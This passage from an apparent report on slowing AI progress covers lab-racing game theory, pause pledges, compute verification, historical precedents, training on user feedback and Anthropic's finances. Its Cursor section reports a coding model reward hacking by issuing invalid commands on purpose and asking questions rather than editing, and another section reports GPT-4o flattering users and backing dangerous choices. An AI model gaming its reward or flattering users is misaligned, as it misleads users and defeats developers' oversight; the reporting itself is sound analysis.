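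Two economic models suggest an answer to her question. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the best AI model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and more likely as the gap grows. The firms care only about profit. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high, a firm in the lead pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In the middle range both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster and firms are more patient, and harder when firms can hide their best models, because one could then build a long lead before its rival responds.

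*Racing to Ruin* adds uncertainty about whether the other firm is rational or will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. Two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if they trust each other a great deal. At middling levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and better monitoring can do harm before it does good. A firm that can soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping together becomes stable again. Both models have only two players, and a world with half a dozen labs and two rival governments is probably harder to coordinate. But the models show why four billionaires who agree in private might still need inspectors.

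### Promises and penalties

People can also solve a collective-action problem by making promises that take effect only if enough others join. Suppose five labs are considering a pause. Each lab that pauses loses 3 points of business but adds safety worth 1 point to every lab. If all five pause, each gains 5 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. But a lab that pauses alone gains 1 and loses 3, so none wants to start. Now suppose the labs are offered a contract that takes effect only when all five have signed. A lab that signs loses nothing if another refuses and gains 2 if everyone signs, so it never does better by refusing.

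Any one lab can block this contract by refusing to sign. If four signatures are enough for it to take effect, one refusal no longer blocks it, and the four labs that pause still gain 1 each. But the fifth lab gains 4 by staying out, so each lab would prefer to be that fifth lab. A real agreement would need a threshold low enough to reach and high enough to make joining worthwhile.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international system that could slow development, while acknowledging that no lab could realistically step back alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that September for safety and security work. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, as Anews' *OpenAI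 proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI well enough, but he didn't say where the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

A conditional promise can also let a lab look responsible without giving anything up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, made this complaint about an earlier offer by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". The blogger also criticised the company's decision in late 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, because only Anthropic knew the original date, only Anthropic would decide when its safety work was finished, and it kept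 releasing products in the meantime. The delay is still evidence that a lab can hold back alone for a short time, but it is little guide to whether Anthropic would hold back for a year. The blogger's objection to the conditional promise would be much weaker if a lab named the rivals that had to join and let outsiders check that it kept its word.

A penalty can make companies hold back even when promises fail. In the earlier race, building was worth 2 points more than holding back, so a fine worth more than 2 points would make holding back the better choice. A government can impose such a fine on every company in its territory. Companies may need a government's help even for a voluntary agreement. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that it isn't clear competition authorities would let rivals slow down together, a problem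 Amodei acknowledged. His plan had three steps: giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, agreement among companies in democracies, and then agreement among governments worldwide. Anthropic adopted only the first on its own.

### How few would have to agree

A slowdown is easier to agree on when fewer people have to agree. Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for this. The essay *Keep the Future Human* likewise argues that global limits on AI would need less international cooperation than people might think.

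The supply of AI chips supports this view because it depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, Nvidia designs a large share of the ones used for AI, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they use. A handful of governments could therefore limit how many new chips anyone receives. But they can't easily recall the millions already in use, and China is working hard to replace the foreign machines and chips it can't buy. Controlling supply is better suited to slowing AI over several years than to stopping it quickly.

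Nearly all frontier labs are in the United States or China, so those two governments could do most of what is needed to slow or stop progress toward AGI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose that the two lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but a billion users could keep their chatbots and other safe applications that exist today.

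If the United States alone paused, Chinese labs would have no new American models to copy, which would slow them down. But they would also narrow the American lead, leaving American labs less room to pause later, when a pause might matter more. Which effect is larger depends on how much the Chinese labs rely on copying.

### Checking that others have stopped

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. For AI, computing power is the obvious thing to check, because large training runs are hard to hide. If a frontier model takes 10²⁷ operations to train and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a 100-day run would need about 290,000 chips. With cooling, they might draw around 400 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Satellites can photograph buildings large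 enough to hold that many chips, and utilities know who is buying the electricity.

Inspectors who find a data centre would still need to learn what its chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Manufacturers could register each chip so that inspectors could count them later. Operators could keep records of the work they run, and inspectors could rerun random samples to check that the results match. Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips communicate, which would hamper large training runs more than ordinary use. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators, who would watch from inside the company, to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Employees who report violations would also be valuable, because a big secret project needs many people to keep quiet.

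Better algorithms gradually undermine all checks based on size. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, the run that needed 290,000 chips would need about 11,000 after three years and 400 after six, few enough to fit in a large room. A treaty that capped training at a hundredth of today's largest run would block a model with today's best abilities for only about four years unless its members lowered the cap. Each time they lowered it, more businesses would object.

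For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. The research restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce, because people can share a new idea by email. In a passage quoted by Grace, Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the most powerful developers only delays the problem unless hardware and software both stop improving everywhere. He is probably right about a permanent stop, but a ten-year delay would only require inspectors to keep ahead of improvements in algorithms for that long.

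### What people have held back before

Supporters of restraint often point to history, but their examples differ a great deal in how much people gave up.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They feared accidentally making dangerous new microbes. Researchers generally complied for about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules in February 1975. Genentech was founded the following year, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982. The scientists gave up a few months of work and no existing income. Sharpe credits Asilomar with helping the field advance more safely. It is a good precedent for a short pause that ends in rules, but a poor one for stopping a technology.

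Human reproductive cloning is closer to a real stop. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, though there was no binding world treaty and the United States never passed a federal ban. Almost 30 years later, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Grace finds this striking because clones of exceptional people might make a country more competitive. But countries gave up very little that people wanted. The benefits would be slow to arrive, as Barnett and colleagues pointed out, and few parents want a clone. Cloning also often fails in animals, so a clinic that tried it with people would risk dead or disabled children.

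Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. Many countries prohibit its use in pregnancy, and by 2018 scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to try. That year He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The rules failed to prevent this first case, but nobody has confirmed another since. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already avoid it by having doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so holding back on editing has meant giving up little medical benefit. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive had $30 million for research into embryo editing, and investment like this may put more pressure on the norm than one researcher did.

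If one AGI project is enough to cause a disaster, a rule against building AGI fails the first time someone breaks it. By contrast, the birth of two gene-edited children did not endanger everybody else. This difference matters more for stopping AGI than for slowing it.

Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent, because the ban was formal and one of its main sponsors broke it. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, prohibited countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. Many of these people worked at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least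 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

The convention had no system of inspections, and inspectors would have struggled because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The United States could take the risk because it had nuclear weapons and expected little military benefit from biological ones. Sharpe notes that there was no commercial market to give up either. A country that gave up AGI would be giving up something it thought might be decisive, and if its rival cheated for 14 years, a defector's warning might come too late.

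Supersonic airliners show that organised citizens can defeat a prestigious project. In the 1960s the American government paid Boeing to develop one, and airlines reserved more than 100. Campaigners warned about sonic booms and pollution, and Congress ended the funding in 1971 after the government had spent roughly $1 billion. Two years later, regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over American land. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered its repeal. Britain and France built Concorde anyway and flew it across the Atlantic until 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and few airlines wanted it. The campaigners had opposed a weak business, whereas AI companies have far more customers than Concorde ever did.

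Some countries gave up nuclear power even though it was valuable to them. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum, and Germany closed its own in 2023, although nuclear plants had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. In the United States, regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Protests and safety rules were part of the reason, but reactors also became very expensive and electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and China built dozens. So opposition slowed nuclear power by decades in some countries without stopping it worldwide. The countries that closed plants could burn coal or gas instead, and they didn't have to fear being conquered by a neighbour with more reactors.

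None of these cases involved rival powers giving up something they all expected to bring both huge profits and a decisive military advantage. The closest are the nuclear weapons agreements Sharpe lists, such as the 1963 ban on testing them in the atmosphere and the 1967 ban on placing them in orbit. Both involved the United States and the Soviet Union, and each had some ability to detect the other's violations. But the test ban moved most explosions underground and did not end the arms race. Sharpe also warns that many of the successes date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for cooperation.

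The history of restraining other technologies supports slowing AI more than stopping it, but AGI differs from gene editing and germ weapons in two ways that favour restraint. First, a gene-editing laboratory or a germ weapons plant can fit in an ordinary building, whereas today's largest AI training runs need buildings large enough to spot by satellite. Second, a country that secretly made anthrax could hope to use it on others, whereas a government that believed it might lose control of AGI would have reason to fear its own project as well as its rival's.

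## How much users' conversations and feedback improve the models

Users can make a model more pleasant to work with without making it better at hard problems, and there is much stronger evidence that they do the first than the second. AI companies tell users that using a model helps improve it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who share their content help make the company's models more accurate, safer and more capable in general. If that is right, even someone who uses ChatGPT for free brings AGI a little closer.

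### How a conversation becomes training data

To learn from its users, a company has to store what they do and train models on it later. The most obvious data is thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which engineers can use alongside paid workers' comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most people never click, and those who do may not be typical users.

People's behaviour supplies far more data. A model's edit was probably useful if the programmer keeps it in her code, but probably not if she replies that the program still crashes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users corrected or clarified something to get a better answer in about 26.5% of their messages, and expressed praise in only 1.25%. At the same rate, a company that received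 a billion messages a day would collect about 265 million corrections or clarifications daily.

A company can also train on the conversations as text. The model then learns what real requests and code look like, and what happened when an AI agent ran a command. But it can also learn to copy the old answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using conversations in which some of the answers came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers general requests, and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

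Conversations can be useful even if nobody trains on them, because they show staff what people want from AI and where it fails. Staff can then write similar practice problems for the models.

### What companies take by default

OpenAI may train on conversations from free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Turning it off excludes only new conversations from training. OpenAI also doesn't train on temporary chats.

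Under terms that Google introduced in September 2025, its Gemini app saves adults' activity by default, and Google may use this activity and a sample of the files they upload to improve its services. Human reviewers read some of the conversations. Google also uses what developers send through the free version of its API, but not through the paid one.

Anthropic was an exception until 2025, when it changed its terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented this as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. The switch in the pop-up window was on by default, so heise online's *Opt-out required* described the change as an opt-out. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user agrees to training, and for 30 days otherwise. Even if a user declines,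 Anthropic may train on answers they have rated and on conversations that its safety systems flag.

Anthropic said the change would help it detect harmful content more accurately and help future models "improve at skills like coding, analysis, and reasoning", which matter for AGI. The company had stood out among its competitors by not using this data, so it presumably expected the gains to justify giving up that reputation.

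Coding tools collect data too. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, has used what people type into the individual versions of its Copilot assistant, and what they get back, to improve its AI models, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Users can opt out. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, may train on users' code, prompts and actions if they turn off its "Privacy Mode", according to *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

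Business customers get stronger protections against training on their data. OpenAI says it does not train on data from its business products or its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes the same promise in *Is my data used for model training?*, except for feedback that customers choose to send. Google promises not to train its general models on its Workspace customers' data without permission, and GitHub exempted its Business and Enterprise plans from the 2026 change. These promises keep much skilled work out of training. A student on the free plan may therefore contribute more training data than an engineer who spends a week directing Claude through her employer's account, although the engineer's use may bring Anthropic revenue.

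Companies might use much less data than their terms let them collect. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that developers typically discard what users' replies reveal about a model's mistakes. Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, wrote in 2025 that post-training depended mainly on data that experts had prepared. Both descriptions seem at odds with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. One explanation is that labs do train on conversations but get most of the data they need from other sources.

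### A new model every five hours

The most detailed public account of a company learning from its users comes from Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train Composer, its own coding model, on the reactions of people using it.

Coding models normally practise in simulated environments, where a program runs their code and checks it. A computer is easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is not. She may leave out something important, change her mind or dislike a solution that works. Cursor's staff therefore also use real sessions, in a cycle with these steps:

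1. They put the current version of Composer into the product and record billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from people's work with it.
2. They turn users' reactions into rewards.
3. They adjust all the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. They run the new version on a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
5. If it passes, they release it and start again.

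The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training works best when the rewards are for answers from the same version of the model that is being trained. People's reactions to last year's model are therefore less useful for correcting this year's, although a company can keep using ten years of stored forum posts.

Cursor tested the results by giving some users an improved version of Composer 1.5 and others the older one. Edits by the improved version stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains were modest, but Cursor measured them on customers doing real work, which few studies can do.

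The signal is noisy because a programmer may keep a bad edit she didn't read, or delete a good one because her manager cancelled the project. Suppose users keep 50% of one version's edits and 51% of another's. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 39,000 edits from each version to tell them apart reliably. A thousand paid testers making 20 edits a day would need four days to produce the total of 78,000, while a million users at the same rate would need less than six minutes.

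That is a large advantage for a company with many users, but it stops growing once the company has enough of them. With half a million users, the same comparison would take 11 minutes. Training needs much more data than comparing two versions does, so the advantage stops growing at a higher number of users.

Models can also learn to get rewards without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer often has to use tools, such as a command that opens a file. At first, Cursor's staff discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The staff fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

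Another problem, which was harder to spot, came from Composer's reward. Part of it depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its score but asking the user a question could not. Composer began asking for clarification instead of writing code, and its rate of editing fell sharply until the staff changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. But Cursor's staff noticed the drop in edits by monitoring the model themselves, so they couldn't leave quality control to the users.

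Cursor's experiment shows that users preferred the new version to the old one. It's unclear how much of the gain depended on users, because Cursor didn't report a comparison with spending the same computing power on more simulated tasks.

### Learning from what people write next

Jin and colleagues came closer to measuring what users' feedback adds. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the requests in WildChat. When a user had complained about an answer or asked for changes, the researchers had the model rewrite the answer using that message. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy the same way, but this copy wrote its new answers without seeing the earlier answer or the user's reaction.

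| Test | Before training | Trained without users' reactions | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Matching what WildChat users wanted | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |

In all three tests, an AI judge compared the model's answers with those of another model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use general requests, and users' reactions added only 0.5 points to a gain of 14.3 on one and 1.2 points to a gain of 29.9 on the other. In the last test, the judge estimated how a particular user would rate each answer, based on that user's earlier conversations, and the reactions accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained, or 29%. Feedback helped the model suit individual users much more than it helped with general requests.

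Their other method also improved personalisation more than general performance. They summarised each user's preferences, such as a liking for statistics, and rewarded answers that suited that user. The personalisation score was 61.0, compared with 52.7 for a reward that didn't depend on the user. AlpacaEval rose only from 77.0 to 77.9, and Arena-Hard barely changed.

The comparison measures the value of users' reactions but not of their requests, because both copies trained on requests from real people. Realistic requests could account for some of the large gain that both copies made. Paid workers can write requests too, but those in WildChat were slightly more varied than those in HelpSteer2, a widely used training set, and much more varied than those in an older Anthropic set.

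Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 people also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten people. The quality of the feedback mattered even more than the variety of users. Without an AI filter to remove poor examples, gains of around 20 points shrank to around 3.

Jin and colleagues also report that feedback improved reasoning, raising the model's average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 26.5 to 31.8. But the researchers simulated this feedback. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps, and generated messages saying, for instance, that step 3 seemed to contain an error. The result shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but an ordinary user who asks a chatbot for help with a hard problem often can't find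 the faulty step.

### Judging an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to learn from replies without having the model write new answers. They rely on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it reads the user's response. For each token in the original answer, they calculate

Aᵢ = log [P(tokenᵢ | conversation, user's next message) / P(tokenᵢ | conversation)]

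Each P is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the earlier part of the answer. Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, since a negative A means the user's message has made the token look like a mistake.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Suppose the model gave a 60% probability to continuing after YES before it saw the complaint, and 6% afterward. Then A is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training discourages the extra words. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would have been about the same, A would have been close to zero, and training would have changed the model very little. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model is trained on its own probabilities,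 recalculated with the user's reply included.

They trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on every test in the main comparison:

| Test | Before | After, selected conversations | After, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
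| Hard maths and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

With selected conversations, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 points. With random ones, the model still followed instructions a little better, but its score on hard requests fell. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard requests dropped from 9.0 to 7.8. So a model can get noticeably better at giving people what they ask for while getting slightly worse at mathematics and code.

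These experiments may understate what a frontier lab could do. The models were small, the dataset was tiny by a lab's standards, and most of the answers users reacted to came from other models. On the other hand, a typical user's feedback can improve a small model more than a frontier model, because fewer people can correct a model that is better than nearly all its users at a subject such as mathematics.

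Feedback is also likely to become rarer as AI agents work for longer without help. Cursor's users usually react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That is plausible for a website, where the owner can see whether it does what they wanted. But the user may have to redo much of a long scientific analysis to check whether it is right.

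### What SpaceX bought for $60 billion

Cursor, a company with this kind of data, sold for a high price. In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to give Cursor computing power in return for help with its Grok models and an option to buy the business. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

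SpaceX told investors in the *S-1/A* for its share offering that it expected data from Cursor's users to improve the training of its models, including Grok. This data includes the prompts developers write, the rounds of revision they go through and their decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX called it "context-rich" and "verifiable". A coding session is easier to check than a conversation about a novel because it often contains a problem, several attempts and a set of tests that the code eventually passes. Engineers can turn such a session into a practice problem for reinforcement learning.

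If SpaceX had chosen not to buy Cursor, it would have owed the company $10 billion in fees. The purchase price doesn't show what the data alone was worth, because SpaceX also got a fast-growing business, a team of engineers and a way to put Grok in front of programmers. In announcing the completed deal, Cursor (2026) emphasised the access it would gain to SpaceX's chips.

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says its training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data". This is the clearest public case of a large model being trained on user data on a huge scale. According to Oninvest, Musk wrote that new versions of Grok performed better after training on a large amount of Cursor's data. He had just agreed to spend $60 billion on Cursor, and he didn't separate the effect of the data from that of the other changes.

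There were many other changes. The New Indian Express' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* reports that training used tens of thousands of Nvidia's chips and reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of technical tasks. Cursor's engineers also needed problems that even frontier models failed to solve. They described each problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built the practice environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Ordinary user sessions are less useful as a source of these problems because a model learns little from practising tasks it can already do.

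Cursor's result for Grok 4.5 on CursorBench, a coding test that the company designed, also calls for caution. Cursor had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on the test.

By November 2026, Cursor was attributing its progress mainly to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives this explanation and doesn't mention user data, though Cursor may well have used some. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6, which ran at a lower effort setting. Cursor's data may have helped Grok catch up, but Grok still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored 51.8% on Cursor's own test.

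### When users reward flattery

OpenAI learned in 2025 that users' approval can make a model worse. On 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. People posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and supporting dangerous decisions, such as stopping prescribed medicine. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

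In its account of what had gone wrong, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If popularity makes up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so a modest change in the weighting can change its behaviour a lot.

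OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and users' reactions instead. This is a reason to be careful with Cursor's results too, though less so, because users are less likely to approve of code that doesn't run than of undeserved praise.

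Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of a related weakness in their method. It can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour, so people could deliberately train the model to mislead or to break its rules.

The GPT-4o episode shows that users' ratings greatly affected the manner of one of the world's most widely used models. But nobody suggested that the flattering version was better at mathematics, and a lab that wants to build AGI has good reason to give such ratings little weight.

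### What labs use instead

Labs have several other sources of feedback, and most of them are better suited to raising ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero with verifiable rewards, so nobody had to rate its answers. The model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. The experiments with users' reactions used different models and much less computing power, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But R1-Zero shows that a model can get much better at reasoning without any feedback from users.

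AI models can also do the judging. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against a list of written principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, one model sorted the users' messages, another filtered the rewrites, and others scored most of the results. When the filter accounts for most of the gain, it is hard to tell how much the users contributed.

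Labs pay people to judge work that neither a program nor a model can judge reliably. Reuters reported in 2025 that the data-labelling firm Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and mark tasks for AI labs, said in October 2025 that it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, which comes to about $550 million a year.

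This spending is good evidence that free feedback has limits. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users at the time, and if their conversations could have replaced experts' work, the industry would have had little reason to pay so much for it. A lab can pay a doctor to find every error in a diagnosis, which a patient can't do. Companies still value users' data. Anthropic changed its terms to get more of it, and SpaceX bought a company partly for it. Experts can show a model how to do difficult work, and users show which work people want done and which mistakes annoy them.

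### Pleasanter products and abler models

There is good evidence that learning from users makes a product better to use. Cursor's customers kept more of the new version's edits and complained less. In a study by Jin and colleagues, ten people compared answers and preferred the models trained on user data to the original model more than 70% of the time. The research on personalisation also supports this.

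The evidence that users' data raises general ability is weak. Reactions from real users added about a point to general scores in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found small and sometimes negative changes on hard problems. Coding is the most likely exception, since coding sessions contain checkable work and companies are paying heavily for them. Better coding models matter more for AGI than friendlier chatbots do, because AI companies use them in their own research. So users' data probably speeds progress somewhat, and a professional programmer's sessions probably contribute far more than casual conversation.

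A lab could measure the effect by training several copies of one model with equal computing power. One copy would get extra synthetic and expert data instead of user data. Another would get users' requests without their reactions, and a third would get both. The lab would test all of them on new problems with checkable answers, and separately ask people which they preferred. It could repeat the experiment with 1%, 10% and 100% of its user data to find out whether data from the last few hundred million users improves the model at all.

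The result would be easiest to interpret as a difference in computing power. Suppose the copy without user data needed 5% more computation to match the others. If the computing power a lab could use for training doubled every year, the lab would have that extra 5% about 26 days later. If the copy needed twice as much computation, the delay would be a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have the data, chips and staff to run this test, but neither has given a figure when asking people for their conversations.

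## How much slower progress would be if people used AI less

Labs haven't quantified what users' conversations are worth to them, but Anthropic has published what its users pay. US law required it to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and an amendment a week later. Outsiders can use these filings to trace customers' money into research and estimate what would happen if that money stopped.

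### From a payment to a stronger model

Anthropic plans to build stronger models by reinvesting revenue in research, staff and computing infrastructure, much like the "flywheel" that OpenAI described, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, repeats a joke that labs sell inference to convince investors to fund bigger training runs.

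In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Of every $100, Anthropic spent about $15 on the computing power to serve customers and at least $36 on training, research and its own use of Claude.

Investors have given Anthropic far more money than customers have. Business Today reported that the company had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. Six months later it had about $132 billion, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). The increase was nearly seven times what customers paid over the same period. In November the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of $79 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies, according to *From record IPO to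 market surge* (Israel National News, 2026).

Anthropic therefore doesn't need next month's subscriptions to pay for next month's research. But investors put in this money after revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, and they react strongly when growth disappoints. Revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, when the company also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In early October, potential buyers of the shares valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances that month (The Paypers, 2026, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*). That drop was about 30 times third-quarter revenue. Shares in other AI and chip companies were also falling that autumn,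 so slower growth was probably only part of the reason.

Anthropic orders computing capacity so far ahead that what customers pay this winter will mostly affect how many chips its researchers have in late 2027 and 2028.

### Which labs depend on individual customers

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, or about 17% of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, around 80% of its revenue came from customers who pay by usage (The Indian Express, 2026), so subscriptions supplied at most about a fifth. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026).

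OpenAI depends much more on individuals. If its 50 million subscribers in March 2026 paid an average of $20 a month, they provided $1 billion of its $2 billion in monthly revenue. According to The Paypers, by October OpenAI was telling investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. If individuals still supplied half, they were paying about $25 billion a year.

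Google hardly needs AI subscribers. Its search business had more revenue from July to September 2026 than OpenAI would have in a year at October's rate. Part of what customers pay its rival Anthropic for Claude also goes to Google, because Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

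### Three falls in demand

Anthropic's spending commitments determine how long it could keep operating after losing customers. By the end of September 2026, or shortly afterwards, it had agreed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That leaves about $378 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, an average of about $116 billion a year.

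A simple calculation can compare different losses of customers. It makes these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts with $237 billion, which is its cash and short-term investments in June plus the money it raised in November.
- Its revenue would otherwise stay at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.
- Its costs apart from computing power stay at about $22 billion a year.
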